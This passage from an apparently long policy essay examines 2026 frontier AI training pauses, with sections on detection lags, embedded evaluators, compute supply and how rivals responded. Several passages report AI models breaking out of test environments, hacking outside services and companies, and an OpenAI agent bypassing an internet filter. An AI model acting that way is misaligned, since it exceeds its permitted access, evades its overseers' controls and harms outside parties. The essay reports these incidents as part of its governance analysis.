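With these values, a lag of a few weeks determines the outcome only when the danger is barely high enough to justify pacing. The labs' beliefs about how dangerous racing is matter far more. Both labs could still race at any lag, so good information makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

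In the model, a system does harm only after deployment, so the model probably understates the risk of hidden work. Hindustan Times reports that, according to the S-1, four Anthropic models reached outside computer systems during safety tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours.

### A pause that ends after six weeks

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops never restarts, so rivals need to learn of the stop only once. They leave restarts to future work. A lab that paused in November may have resumed by December, so a rival that wanted to match the pause would need to keep confirming that it was still in effect.

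A six-week delay to pretraining also doesn't offer the reward that makes stopping attractive in that model, where the danger vanishes once both firms stop. Anthropic has postponed one kind of training while its other research continues, so a rival that did the same would temporarily remove only a small part of the danger.

The models also can't show whether rivals would speed up to fill the gap, because both set a top speed and a firm that is already racing can't go faster. In *Racing to Ruin*, a rival can only carry on or stop, so the offset share is always 0 or less.

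AI developers would also want to stop second, and this matters more when a pause is short. Suppose a rival needs three weeks to be convinced that a six-week pause is real and another week to wind down its own run. Both labs are then paused at the same time for only two weeks. Anthropic reduced this problem by disclosing its delay before the delay began, which gave an attentive rival time to prepare.

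The restart is harder to observe. Anthropic gave January as the date but said it might extend the delay, so a rival that had also stopped would not know when to resume. A rival that had halted completely would lose three weeks if it learned of the restart three weeks late.

### What an embedded evaluator could confirm

Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with "employee-like access", WPXI reports. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that such an evaluator could shorten or remove the detection lag by revealing a lab's internal progress before deployment. They name METR as an example.

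An evaluator already at the lab before a pause could see the original schedule, which would settle the dispute caused by the November date. During the pause, the evaluator could check records of which jobs ran on which chips to see whether a large pretraining run was under way and where the freed compute had gone. The evaluator could then tell rivals each week that no such run had started, without revealing how the lab trains its models. The evaluator could also use these records to check whether Anthropic keeps to its 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone checking this.

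METR's first long stay at Anthropic lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its findings on 5 November. The public would have learned about an event on the first day 85 days later, and about one on the last day seven days later. The average delay is 46 days, which is longer than a six-week pause. The stay also ended before the postponed run was due to begin. Evaluators who want to help rivals respond to a pause would have to publish their findings during the pause.

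Rivals would also have to take much of this on trust. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times. An evaluator could confirm that a run had not started but, with that much uncertainty about even a large change, could hardly measure how much a six-week delay had slowed progress.

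Even with very good access, an evaluator might miss a run on chips the lab had secretly rented, and could not guarantee that the lab would still be paused next month. Evaluators at Anthropic also can't tell Anthropic whether OpenAI has paused, only the reverse. If only one lab's pause is easy to confirm, its rival can keep training at little risk while it waits for the evaluator's report. A joint pause would be easier to arrange if both labs already had evaluators in place and stopped on the same day.

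## How quickly rivals can get more training compute

A rival that wants to exploit a pause can at first use only the chips it already controls. Renting a large block of chips takes a month or more, and building one usually takes over a year, so a six-week pause could end before any extra capacity arrives.

### Chips a lab already has

OpenAI's "code red" is the best-known case of a lab changing direction quickly. On 1 December 2025, Sam Altman sent staff a memo calling for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and asking them to delay other projects, including AI agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He wanted faster responses, better reliability and more personalisation, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025). Google, whose new Gemini model prompted OpenAI's code red,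 had declared its own over ChatGPT three years earlier (Goldman, 2025).

The episode is weak evidence about training compute because Altman moved resources towards an existing product and none of these accounts gives a figure for chips.

A lab that wants to train faster can take chips from its own experiments. Suppose a tenth of its research chips are used for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other research. Moving a ninth of the rest to final runs would double the chips available for those runs. The lab might finish its next model sooner, but it would learn less about how to build the one after that. Its total research compute would not change, so the offset share would rise only if it were calculated from final runs alone.

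A rival can speed up its research by using chips that now serve customers. Suppose it starts with the shares that Gan assumes, 50% of compute for research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers, and raises the research share to 60%. Its research compute grows by 20%. If the pace of research grows with the square root of research compute, research speeds up by about 9.5% (√1.2 ≈ 1.095). In six weeks the rival does work that would otherwise have taken 46 days, so it gains four days. The customers' share falls from 45% to 35%, leaving 22% less compute to serve them.

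If the pausing lab is the same size as the rival and withholds a run that would have used a fifth of its compute, the offset share is 0.5, meaning the rival has replaced half of the missing training compute. The rival gains only four days, or about eight even if its pace grew in direct proportion to research compute.

A lab that divides its compute as Anthropic does would gain less time, at a higher cost. Moving ten percentage points of its compute from customers to research would raise research's share from about 66% to 76%. Research would then go 7% faster, gaining three days over six weeks. Those ten points are more than a third of the compute that served Anthropic's paying customers in the first half of 2026. If revenue fell in the same proportion, Anthropic would lose about $2 billion over six weeks, based on its second-quarter revenue.

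Anthropic could start by moving compute from free users to research. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost the company at most $640 million in that half-year, or about 7% of its compute bill. Moving all of that compute would gain the company roughly two days in six weeks, but it would also lose some free users who might later have paid.

Some chips may also be hard to switch to training, even though Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes Anthropic's warning that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly. A site built for answering millions of short requests may work badly for a frontier training run.

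### Renting more

SpaceX made two of the largest known compute rentals to rival AI developers in 2026. It leased Anthropic and Google much of the capacity of its Colossus data centres, which it had built for its own Grok models.

Anthropic announced its lease of Colossus 1 on 6 May. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic turns to Elon Musk-owned SpaceX for AI compute*, SpaceX was to supply the 300 megawatts within a month, and Elon Musk said he decided on the deal after spending time with Anthropic's leaders the week before. The whole process may therefore have taken about five weeks. If a rival learned of a six-week pause at its start and got chips as quickly, it would have them for only the last week of the pause.

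Google's lease took longer to reach full size. Hürriyet Daily News' *SpaceX signs pre-IPO deal to provide AI computing to Google* reports that Google signed on 5 June for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, at a reduced fee until October and $920 million a month after that. Google described the chips as "bridge capacity" to meet customer demand. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Google Are Paying SpaceX $2.17 Billion Every Month* reports that if SpaceX failed to deliver the chips on time, Google could cancel or accept fewer chips for a lower fee.

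Both companies rented mainly to serve customers. Anthropic had planned for roughly tenfold growth in 2026 and was on track for 80-fold, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. Rented capacity can still help training indirectly, because serving customers from Colossus frees other chips that Anthropic could use to train models.

Leases also last much longer than a short pause. According to Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO*, Musk described the original agreement with Anthropic as a 180-day lease, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. At the full fee of $1.25 billion a month, 180 days cost about $7.5 billion. A rival that wanted the chips only for a six-week pause would have to pay for more than four times as long as it needed them. Most labs have other work for the chips afterwards, so the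 minimum term is a smaller obstacle for them than the delay in delivery.

Rental prices give some idea of how easily a lab could find chips at different times in 2026. They fell early in the year, when two common Nvidia chips, the H100 and B200, dropped to about 23% below their January level. Prices began to recover in April and May. By October, the H100 cost 54% more to rent than on 1 January, and the H200, another Nvidia chip, cost 143% more, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian report on data from Ornn. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites the same data provider but gives increases of 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200. Both reports show prices rising, so a rival would have found it easier to rent more compute during a pause in February than during one in November.

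Cloud companies have also raised their list prices. Nebius, which rents out Nvidia chips, charged $4.50 an hour for an H100 and $9.50 for a newer B300 from 1 October, increases of 17% and 21%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At the H100 price, renting 100,000 of them for six weeks would cost about $450 million. Anthropic could easily afford this, since it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, as thezvi notes. Finding 100,000 free chips in one place would be harder.

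Chips seem to cost more per hour when rented in large blocks. Google's fee to SpaceX works out at about $11.50 per chip per hour, more than Nebius charges for a single B300 with no long commitment. The comparison is rough because the fee also covers other processors, memory and related equipment, and SpaceX may not be supplying B300s.

### Why spare chips may not make a training run

In pretraining, thousands of chips each work on a small part of the data, then combine their results before the next step, and repeat this for months. One slow chip or connection can hold up all the others, so a frontier run needs a large block of similar chips with very fast links between them. Training compute therefore arrives in big blocks on fixed dates, and a lab can't build up a frontier run by adding a few chips at a time.

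SpaceX owned one of the largest blocks of chips in the world, Colossus 1, but had trouble using it and rented it to Anthropic. Citing Bloomberg, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company ran into slow communication and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. Tom's Hardware gives the site's mix of chip types as a likely reason for the lease. SpaceX moved its own training to Colossus 2. Colossus 1 was more useful to a competitor with customers to serve than to SpaceX for its next frontier run.

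Chips on the open market come in far smaller lots. On one day in October in China, Shanghai Metals Market's *SMM Computing Power Midday Review* listed offers of two and ten servers on one-year contracts and a buyer seeking 16 to 32. At eight chips per server, the largest of these is 256 chips. A lab would need about 390 lots that size to get 100,000 chips, and they would be scattered across many buildings.

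Chips may also be available for less time than a training run needs. Suppose a frontier run needs 100,000 chips for 100 days, and a rival with no spare chips of its own borrows enough suitable ones for six weeks. The run is 42% complete when the rival has to give them back. It can copy the partly trained model to another site, but the chips there are busy, so it has to interrupt other work or leave the model unfinished.

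Borrowed chips are more useful for smaller jobs. Experiments need fewer chips, and in much of a reinforcement learning run, the model attempts tasks, which separate groups of chips can do at the same time. A rival could therefore use six weeks of spare capacity to improve an existing model, even if it couldn't train a new one.

Because chips arrive in large batches, a small amount of extra compute can occasionally be very valuable. For example, a rival might have 90,000 of the 100,000 chips it needs and expect its next delivery in three months. If it could lease another 10,000 at the same site for the whole run, it could start three months early. That would take an unlikely coincidence, but the number of chips a rival obtains is still an imperfect guide to how much sooner it reaches the frontier.

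The offset share is also harder to estimate because new compute arrives in large batches. A rival may start a large run during a competitor's pause only because chips it ordered more than a year earlier have just arrived.

### Building more

Anthropic attributes its rising revenue per dollar of compute partly to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months in advance. Its contracts, listed by Tom's Hardware, show that a lab now has to plan far ahead.

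| Supplier | When Anthropic gets the capacity | Can Anthropic end the deal early? |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI (Nvidia chips) | Full delivery expected in December 2026 | Yes, with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Microsoft (Nvidia chips) | Contract starts in November 2026 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches it or fails to deliver |
| Broadcom (TPUs) | Some in 2026, more from 2027 | No, except on default |
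| AMD (its own chips) | First capacity in 2027 | Only if AMD seriously breaches it |
| Google and others (reserved TPUs) | 2028 to 2031 | Not stated |

Construction can go much faster than this. SpaceX's team built Colossus 1 in 122 days, partly by using mobile gas turbines and large batteries to avoid a long wait for a grid connection. That is still almost three times as long as a six-week pause, and a lab trying to repeat it would need a site, chips and generators ready at the start.

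Electricity supply is often among the hardest parts of an expansion to speed up. Developers now plan gas plants to supply their data centres directly instead of relying only on utilities. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of these planned plants, almost 600 times the capacity of Colossus 1, though many may never produce electricity. Anthropic warned investors that permits, legal challenges and supply problems could delay power connections, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. The company also listed possible shortages of chips and data centre equipment. AI chips also need fast memory. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and a new memory factory takes years to build.

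More money would not shorten these waits by much, because the largest companies are already spending at a record rate. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. All of them except Microsoft now invest more than their operations bring in, so they would need more outside capital or cuts elsewhere to increase their investment further.

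Mreža's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci* reports an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI chip capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But buyers reserved much of that capacity long ago, so a lab that learns of a rival's pause can't quickly claim a share of it.

A longer pause would give rivals time to order more compute, so construction could raise the offset share of a two-year pause. A series of short pauses would also give rivals time to order more if they came to expect the pauses and planned for more capacity than they could otherwise use profitably.

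### What happens to the pausing lab's chips

Rivals may not have to build anything if the pausing lab gives up some of its compute. If it keeps the chips for experiments, safety work or customers, rivals might still benefit a little, indirectly. Anthropic, for example, buys short-term compute when customers want more than it can supply. A lab in that position could use its freed chips for customers and rent less, which would leave more capacity for its competitors to rent.

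When a lab gives up chips, it adds to the supply that everyone else can rent, which lowers the price. Other users then rent more, and data centre owners offer less or build less. The share of the released chips that other users take up depends on how strongly each side responds to the price.

Suppose the pausing lab uses 20 of the market's 100 units of compute and everyone else uses 80. Suppose also that for every 1% the price falls, others use 1% more compute and suppliers offer 0.1% less. A 1% fall then leads others to take 0.8 more units and suppliers to withdraw 0.1, so others get 0.8 of every 0.9 units the lab releases, or 89%. If the lab releases 4.5 units, the price has to fall by about 5% before the market absorbs them all.

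Now let suppliers offer 2% less for every 1% that the price falls. Others still take an extra 0.8 units, but suppliers withdraw 2, so others get only 29% of what the lab releases. In general, the share that others take is

(1 − s)d / ((1 − s)d + e)

Here s is the pausing lab's share of the market. When the price falls by 1%, others increase their use by d% and suppliers reduce what they offer by e%. Economists call d and e elasticities. The table keeps s at 20%.

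| Response of supply (e) | d = 0.5 | d = 1 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 89% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 62% | 76% |
| 2 | 17% | 29% | 44% |

Over a few weeks, the price elasticity of compute supply (e) is probably close to zero. A company that owns a finished data centre has little reason to switch it off if rents fall by 5%. Over several years the company can order fewer chips, so e is larger, and more of the compute the pausing lab gives up is never built instead of going to rivals.

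When the supply of compute is fixed, rivals can't add any during a pause if the pausing lab keeps its chips, so the offset share stays near 0. If the lab releases compute, other users end up with nearly all of it, which could raise the offset share considerably.

The 89% covers every other company that uses AI chips, so it is not an offset share. If frontier rivals accounted for a quarter of that group's use and responded to the price like everyone else, they would get about 22% of the released compute. If they used half of that compute for research, the offset share would be about 0.11. But one large lease can give a single frontier competitor all the released chips, as the SpaceX case shows.

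SpaceX comes closest to a documented example of a developer releasing compute to rivals, although it did not pause on safety grounds. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company now makes more than half its money from these rentals while Musk sidelines some internal projects, including the Grok Imagine image generator. SpaceX told investors in its listing documents that it had enough capacity for both its own training and its compute customers, according to IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?* The chips it rented out may therefore have been surplus, in which case its rivals gained compute without SpaceX slowing its own training.

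A lab that wanted to release its compute for six weeks might be unable to. Anthropic told investors in September that about 80% of the $518 billion it then expected to spend on infrastructure was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Its SpaceX contracts are easier to leave, but even if Anthropic gave notice as soon as the initial periods ended, they would run until about the end of April and the end of June 2027, according to a calculation in Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Those dates are months after Anthropic's pretraining delay is due to end. Anthropic could sublet chips in the meantime if its suppliers agreed, but a lab that expects to need them again in January has little reason to.

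If Anthropic left those contracts, the chips would first go back to SpaceX, which is also a rival. In November Musk said that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back, though he expected the opposite to happen. The formula assumes that anyone can bid for the capacity, but a supplier that trains its own models can keep what a customer gives up.

Cheaper compute would also affect how carefully rivals work. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. It finds that subsidising a developer often improves safety if that developer is much more safety-conscious or productive than the others, but can often do harm if it is only somewhat more so. A pausing lab that offered one competitor its chips at a low price would in effect subsidise that competitor. On these results, choosing a slightly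 more careful recipient would not be enough to make the transfer safe.

### Google as a rival and a supplier

Google is the rival best placed to benefit from Anthropic's unused compute. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, Google invests in Anthropic, sells it computing power, resells Claude and competes with Anthropic through Gemini. Amazon has the same four roles. Anthropic told investors that the interests of its large suppliers "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and that its business would suffer if they cut off its compute or raised the price.

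For now, the contracts limit what Google could do during a pause. Anthropic has agreed to pay Google at least $114.5 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Google has no right to cancel if Anthropic slows its training or uses little of the capacity for a month. Some of the chips are also outside Google's buildings. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon and Google eat into Nvidia's AI chip supremacy*, Google supplies TPUs for data centres that Anthropic is setting up in New York, Texas and elsewhere.

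But if Anthropic left part of its rented cloud capacity idle, Google would still collect the minimum payment and might be able to use the idle chips for Gemini. It would have few competitors for them. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA says TPUs are harder to re-lease than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies can use them, UA.News reports in *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Google already trains its models on TPUs, so it could use them with less adjustment than almost anyone else.

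Google would gain as a competitor if Anthropic fell behind, but it would lose as an investor and supplier if Anthropic stopped growing and ordered fewer chips. Google is also short of compute, so it rents from SpaceX while supplying Anthropic. Unless Anthropic left capacity unused during a pause, Google would have to rely mostly on chips it already has to speed up Gemini, and many of those are serving its own customers.

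## What rivals did during the pauses of 2026

No lab stopped training in 2023 when the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked them all to pause for six months, so the pauses of 2026 were the first good chance to see how rivals react to one.

Model releases are the most visible thing rivals do during a pause, but they are poor evidence of a response. Pretraining alone can take months, so a lab that releases a model during a competitor's pause did most of the work beforehand. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, according to 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026), six days before OpenAI announced its first training pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause and a few days before OpenAI made that pause public. Neither company could have been responding. A release is better evidence if the lab brought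 it forward, but outsiders rarely know the original date.

Better evidence would be a rival changing the start date of a training run, signing a new compute contract or raising its spending plan after hearing of the pause. Employees might also explain why their lab changed pace. But the public record will overstate restraint relative to acceleration, because labs have good reason to publicise postponing a run for safety and to keep quiet about bringing one forward in response to a competitor's pause.

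| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Length | When rivals could know | What rivals did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | RL on its latest models meant for release, and its largest planned RL run | Smaller runs, evaluations, other research, products | Two weeks for the RL, and until 28 August for the largest run | 18 August | Anthropic and Meta disclosed slowdowns of their own |
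| Anthropic, August | RL in higher-risk environments, and external cyber evaluations | Its other training and products | Several weeks | 31 August | OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it had already planned |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models, then the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on less capable models | No public restart date | About 25 September | Google released Gemini 4 models, and Anthropic disclosed a delay |
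| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | Other research, existing products | At least six weeks | 26 October, in its S-1 | OpenAI proposed shared limits but announced no matching delay |

### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI's first slowdown of the summer concerned Astra, then an unreleased model. On 7 August the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most serious level in its safety framework. It had reached that conclusion the night before. It halted some internal work on the model, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) from Rep. Lieu's office, and told the White House it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber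 capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a frontier lab committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the announcement.

Rivals heard about the training pause much later. On 18 August OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause followed a July incident in which its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites the findings about Astra and rapid progress in the company's internal research.

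OpenAI used the two weeks to secure its research environments, attack them to look for weaknesses and expand its monitoring. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold and carried out smaller runs to gather evidence that the large one would be safe, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Its other research and product work continued.

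Rivals learned of the two-week pause only after it had ended. They knew about the hold on the largest run for only ten days before OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, according to the company's September post *Path to Astra*. On the estimate in the previous section, a rival that moved a tenth of its compute from customers to research would speed up by about 9.5%, gaining less than one day over those ten days. A rival that expected a longer hold might still have thought the effort worthwhile.

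Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek released an experimental model three days after OpenAI's announcement. That is too soon for DeepSeek to have trained the model in response.

The chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon both said publicly that they were comfortable with other developers leading at the frontier, according to *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026). Both companies still had teams building models, but each had also invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they stood to profit whichever of the two led. Amazon's comments came in July, before the pause.

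### Slowdowns at Anthropic and Meta

On 31 August Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it too had suspended some work, halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. RL environments are simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards, and the riskier ones can include practice at breaking into computer systems.

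Judging by the dates, Anthropic more likely paused because of its own test findings than to imitate OpenAI. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that on 30 July, after staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs, Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests. OpenAI announced its training pause 13 days before Anthropic did, but if Anthropic's pause had already lasted three weeks by 31 August, it began by 10 August, before OpenAI had told anyone about its own.

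Meta is harder to classify. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* presented Meta as OpenAI's opposite. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said a month later that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

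His two positions are consistent. A company can hold back a model it considers unready and still object to slowing down because another company's model is unready. Meta had disclosed in early August that one of its models hacked another company after an outside tester accidentally left it with internet access. That incident could explain the delay, so Meta may not have been responding to OpenAI. Meta also delayed only a launch, and it may have gone on training at full speed.

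### The September essay

Some senior staff wanted more restraint than their companies had shown. In early September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, as Axios reported. His warning was about the technology, and he did not present a competitor's slowdown as the reason for OpenAI to slow down.

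On 12 September Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed three steps:

- AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
- Democratic governments and the industry would work together to govern the pace of AI.
- The United States would seek safety coordination with China while keeping its controls on chip exports.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) reports that Altman agreed frontier development needed pacing and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and that Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right".

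This is the clearest case in 2026 of one lab copying another's safety measure, and it happened within days. But an evaluator takes up very little of a lab's training time. Altman did not offer to pause in reply, and Musk's post contained no commitment. Anthropic itself released Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter meant to restrict its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. This pause went much further than the one in August, which had allowed smaller runs and evaluations to continue.

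OpenAI's account suggests that the incident prompted the pause, though the pause came less than two weeks after Amodei's essay and could be read as a response to his appeal. On 28 September the company halted the rollout of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. It said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

It is unclear when OpenAI resumed training. The company said in September that it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman treat the pause as over and say it came at a "real competitive cost", but they give no restart date.

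The best available clue to when OpenAI resumed is a comment on StanislavKrym's post, in which RogerDearnaley wrote that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much as Anthropic's six-week delay. If OpenAI's pause lasted about that long, it resumed in early November. That date is only a guess, because OpenAI could have been slowed by six weeks in total without stopping for that long.

Google kept launching models. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with access restricted at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). It rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Freedom Bunker is openly hostile to Amodei's proposals and repeats a reaction that contrasts Google's progress with his call for regulation.

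Google could not have pretrained Argon in the five days after OpenAI's pause became public. The last of the four models, Gemini 4 Neon, came out almost eight weeks after the pause, so Google might have done some of that model's reinforcement learning in that time. But Google had a strong reason to hurry anyway. In August, Siegler had described it as having fallen behind again. In September, Google employee Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI was starting to help build better AI. That could have sped up Google's work whether or not OpenAI was training.

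### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining. In the second part of his essay, Amodei explained that the company had decided to require better security and alignment for its next generation of models than it had at the time. Anthropic therefore had specific work to finish during the delay.

As part of this work, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur, and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It is also replacing other companies' software with its own and checking whether major algorithmic advances would make models harder to monitor before using those advances in training.

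The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety projects, mainly from its teams for RL, pretraining and inference (running finished models). If they would otherwise have worked on more capable models, the company gave up some of that work in addition to delaying one run. However, it was also improving its pretraining data and RL environments for the sake of alignment, and some of those improvements could make the delayed run more productive as well.

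Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei had written in October that the company had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead by holding back the Mythos model. Rivals could have closed that gap in the market just by continuing at their usual pace.

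Anthropic's delay may be the best example of a lab slowing down because a rival had. OpenAI disclosed its September pause about a month before Anthropic's S-1 appeared. If Anthropic decided to delay during that month, it knew that one of its closest competitors had stopped training its best models, which made delaying less risky. RogerDearnaley makes a similar argument, and thinks Anthropic was also less worried about Chinese developers because they had begun to fall behind.

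The evidence that OpenAI's pause influenced Anthropic's delay is incomplete. "Recently" could refer to a date before OpenAI's pause, and Amodei's stated reason for the delay is Anthropic's own standards. He says no incident at the company prompted it, which removes one alternative explanation but does not show that OpenAI's pause was a factor. If OpenAI did resume in early November, the two companies' pauses mostly did not overlap.

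If the two companies took turns pausing and each lost about six weeks, the gap between them would stay roughly the same. A third company, most obviously Google, could gain about six weeks on both without training any faster. Its offset share could then be 0 even if it ended up in the lead.

On the day of Amodei's essay, news reports mentioned no matching delay at Google, Meta or SpaceXAI. If one of them had started a run early in response, it would probably not have said so.

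During the delay, SpaceX was due to finish delivering the chips Anthropic had rented from it. SpaceX had agreed to the lease before any of these training pauses, but continuing to deliver the chips would supply Anthropic with compute rather than exploit Anthropic's delay.

Evidence about Chinese labs is even scarcer. Amodei and thezvi agree that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, but neither reports a Chinese developer changing its plans because of an American pause.

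### The proposals of 30 November

In his second essay, Amodei asks Congress to require some of this restraint. He outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace frontier development.

Under his proposed speed limit, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's voluntary wait is only 14 days and exempts safety work. Under the pacing rule, regulators could block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds if safety had not kept up. Competitors would have to meet the same requirements, which would answer his worry about acting alone.

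Competitors have some reason to suspect Anthropic's motives. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that expensive rules let established labs shape the regulations and keep newcomers out. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic was promoting a narrower draft bill in October. Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A rival that saw the delay mainly as lobbying for favourable rules would treat it as weaker evidence of danger.

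Altman and Brockman published their essay the same day. They proposed that the industry limit how far AI may surpass people in intelligence, and raise the limit as safety measures improve. At each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before going further. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same. Tech Trenches objects that they named no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body.

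OpenAI says it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). If OpenAI knows so little about its competitors, it can hardly adjust its pace precisely to theirs, which helps explain why rivals might not respond to each other's pauses.

OpenAI plans to publish its progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Competitors could use these figures to see whether OpenAI's pretraining was still advancing, but they would learn little about a pause in RL, which mainly teaches a model to do tasks. Rivals could have missed OpenAI's two-week pause in August even if they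 had been tracking published perplexity throughout.

In a post about the essay, Altman wrote that for now "the limiters on progress will be around monitorability and alignment". If that is true of OpenAI, the company has less use for extra chips during a competitor's pause, because it would first have to solve its own safety problems. This supports an offset share near 0 for OpenAI at present. But the post is a public statement by a chief executive who wants to appear careful, and OpenAI could solve those problems before the next pause.

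### Why several labs slowed at about the same time

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all held something back between August and mid-September. If they were responding to one another, that would be evidence that a pause encourages others to slow down. But they also had similar problems at about the same time, which could explain why they all held back.

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins on 30 July, and Meta reported its own incident in early August. Each company's slowdown became public after its own incident. Because all three had reason to worry about their own models, outsiders cannot tell how any of them would have responded to the others' pauses alone.

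Google's case complicates both explanations, because evidently neither an incident alone nor the example of its rivals forced it to pause. After an inquiry by *The Wall Street Journal*, Google reported on 18 September that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May. It could also see its competitors slowing down, yet the accounts of these months describe no training pause at Google. Restricting the first access to Argon may have been a precaution, but it did not involve stopping training.

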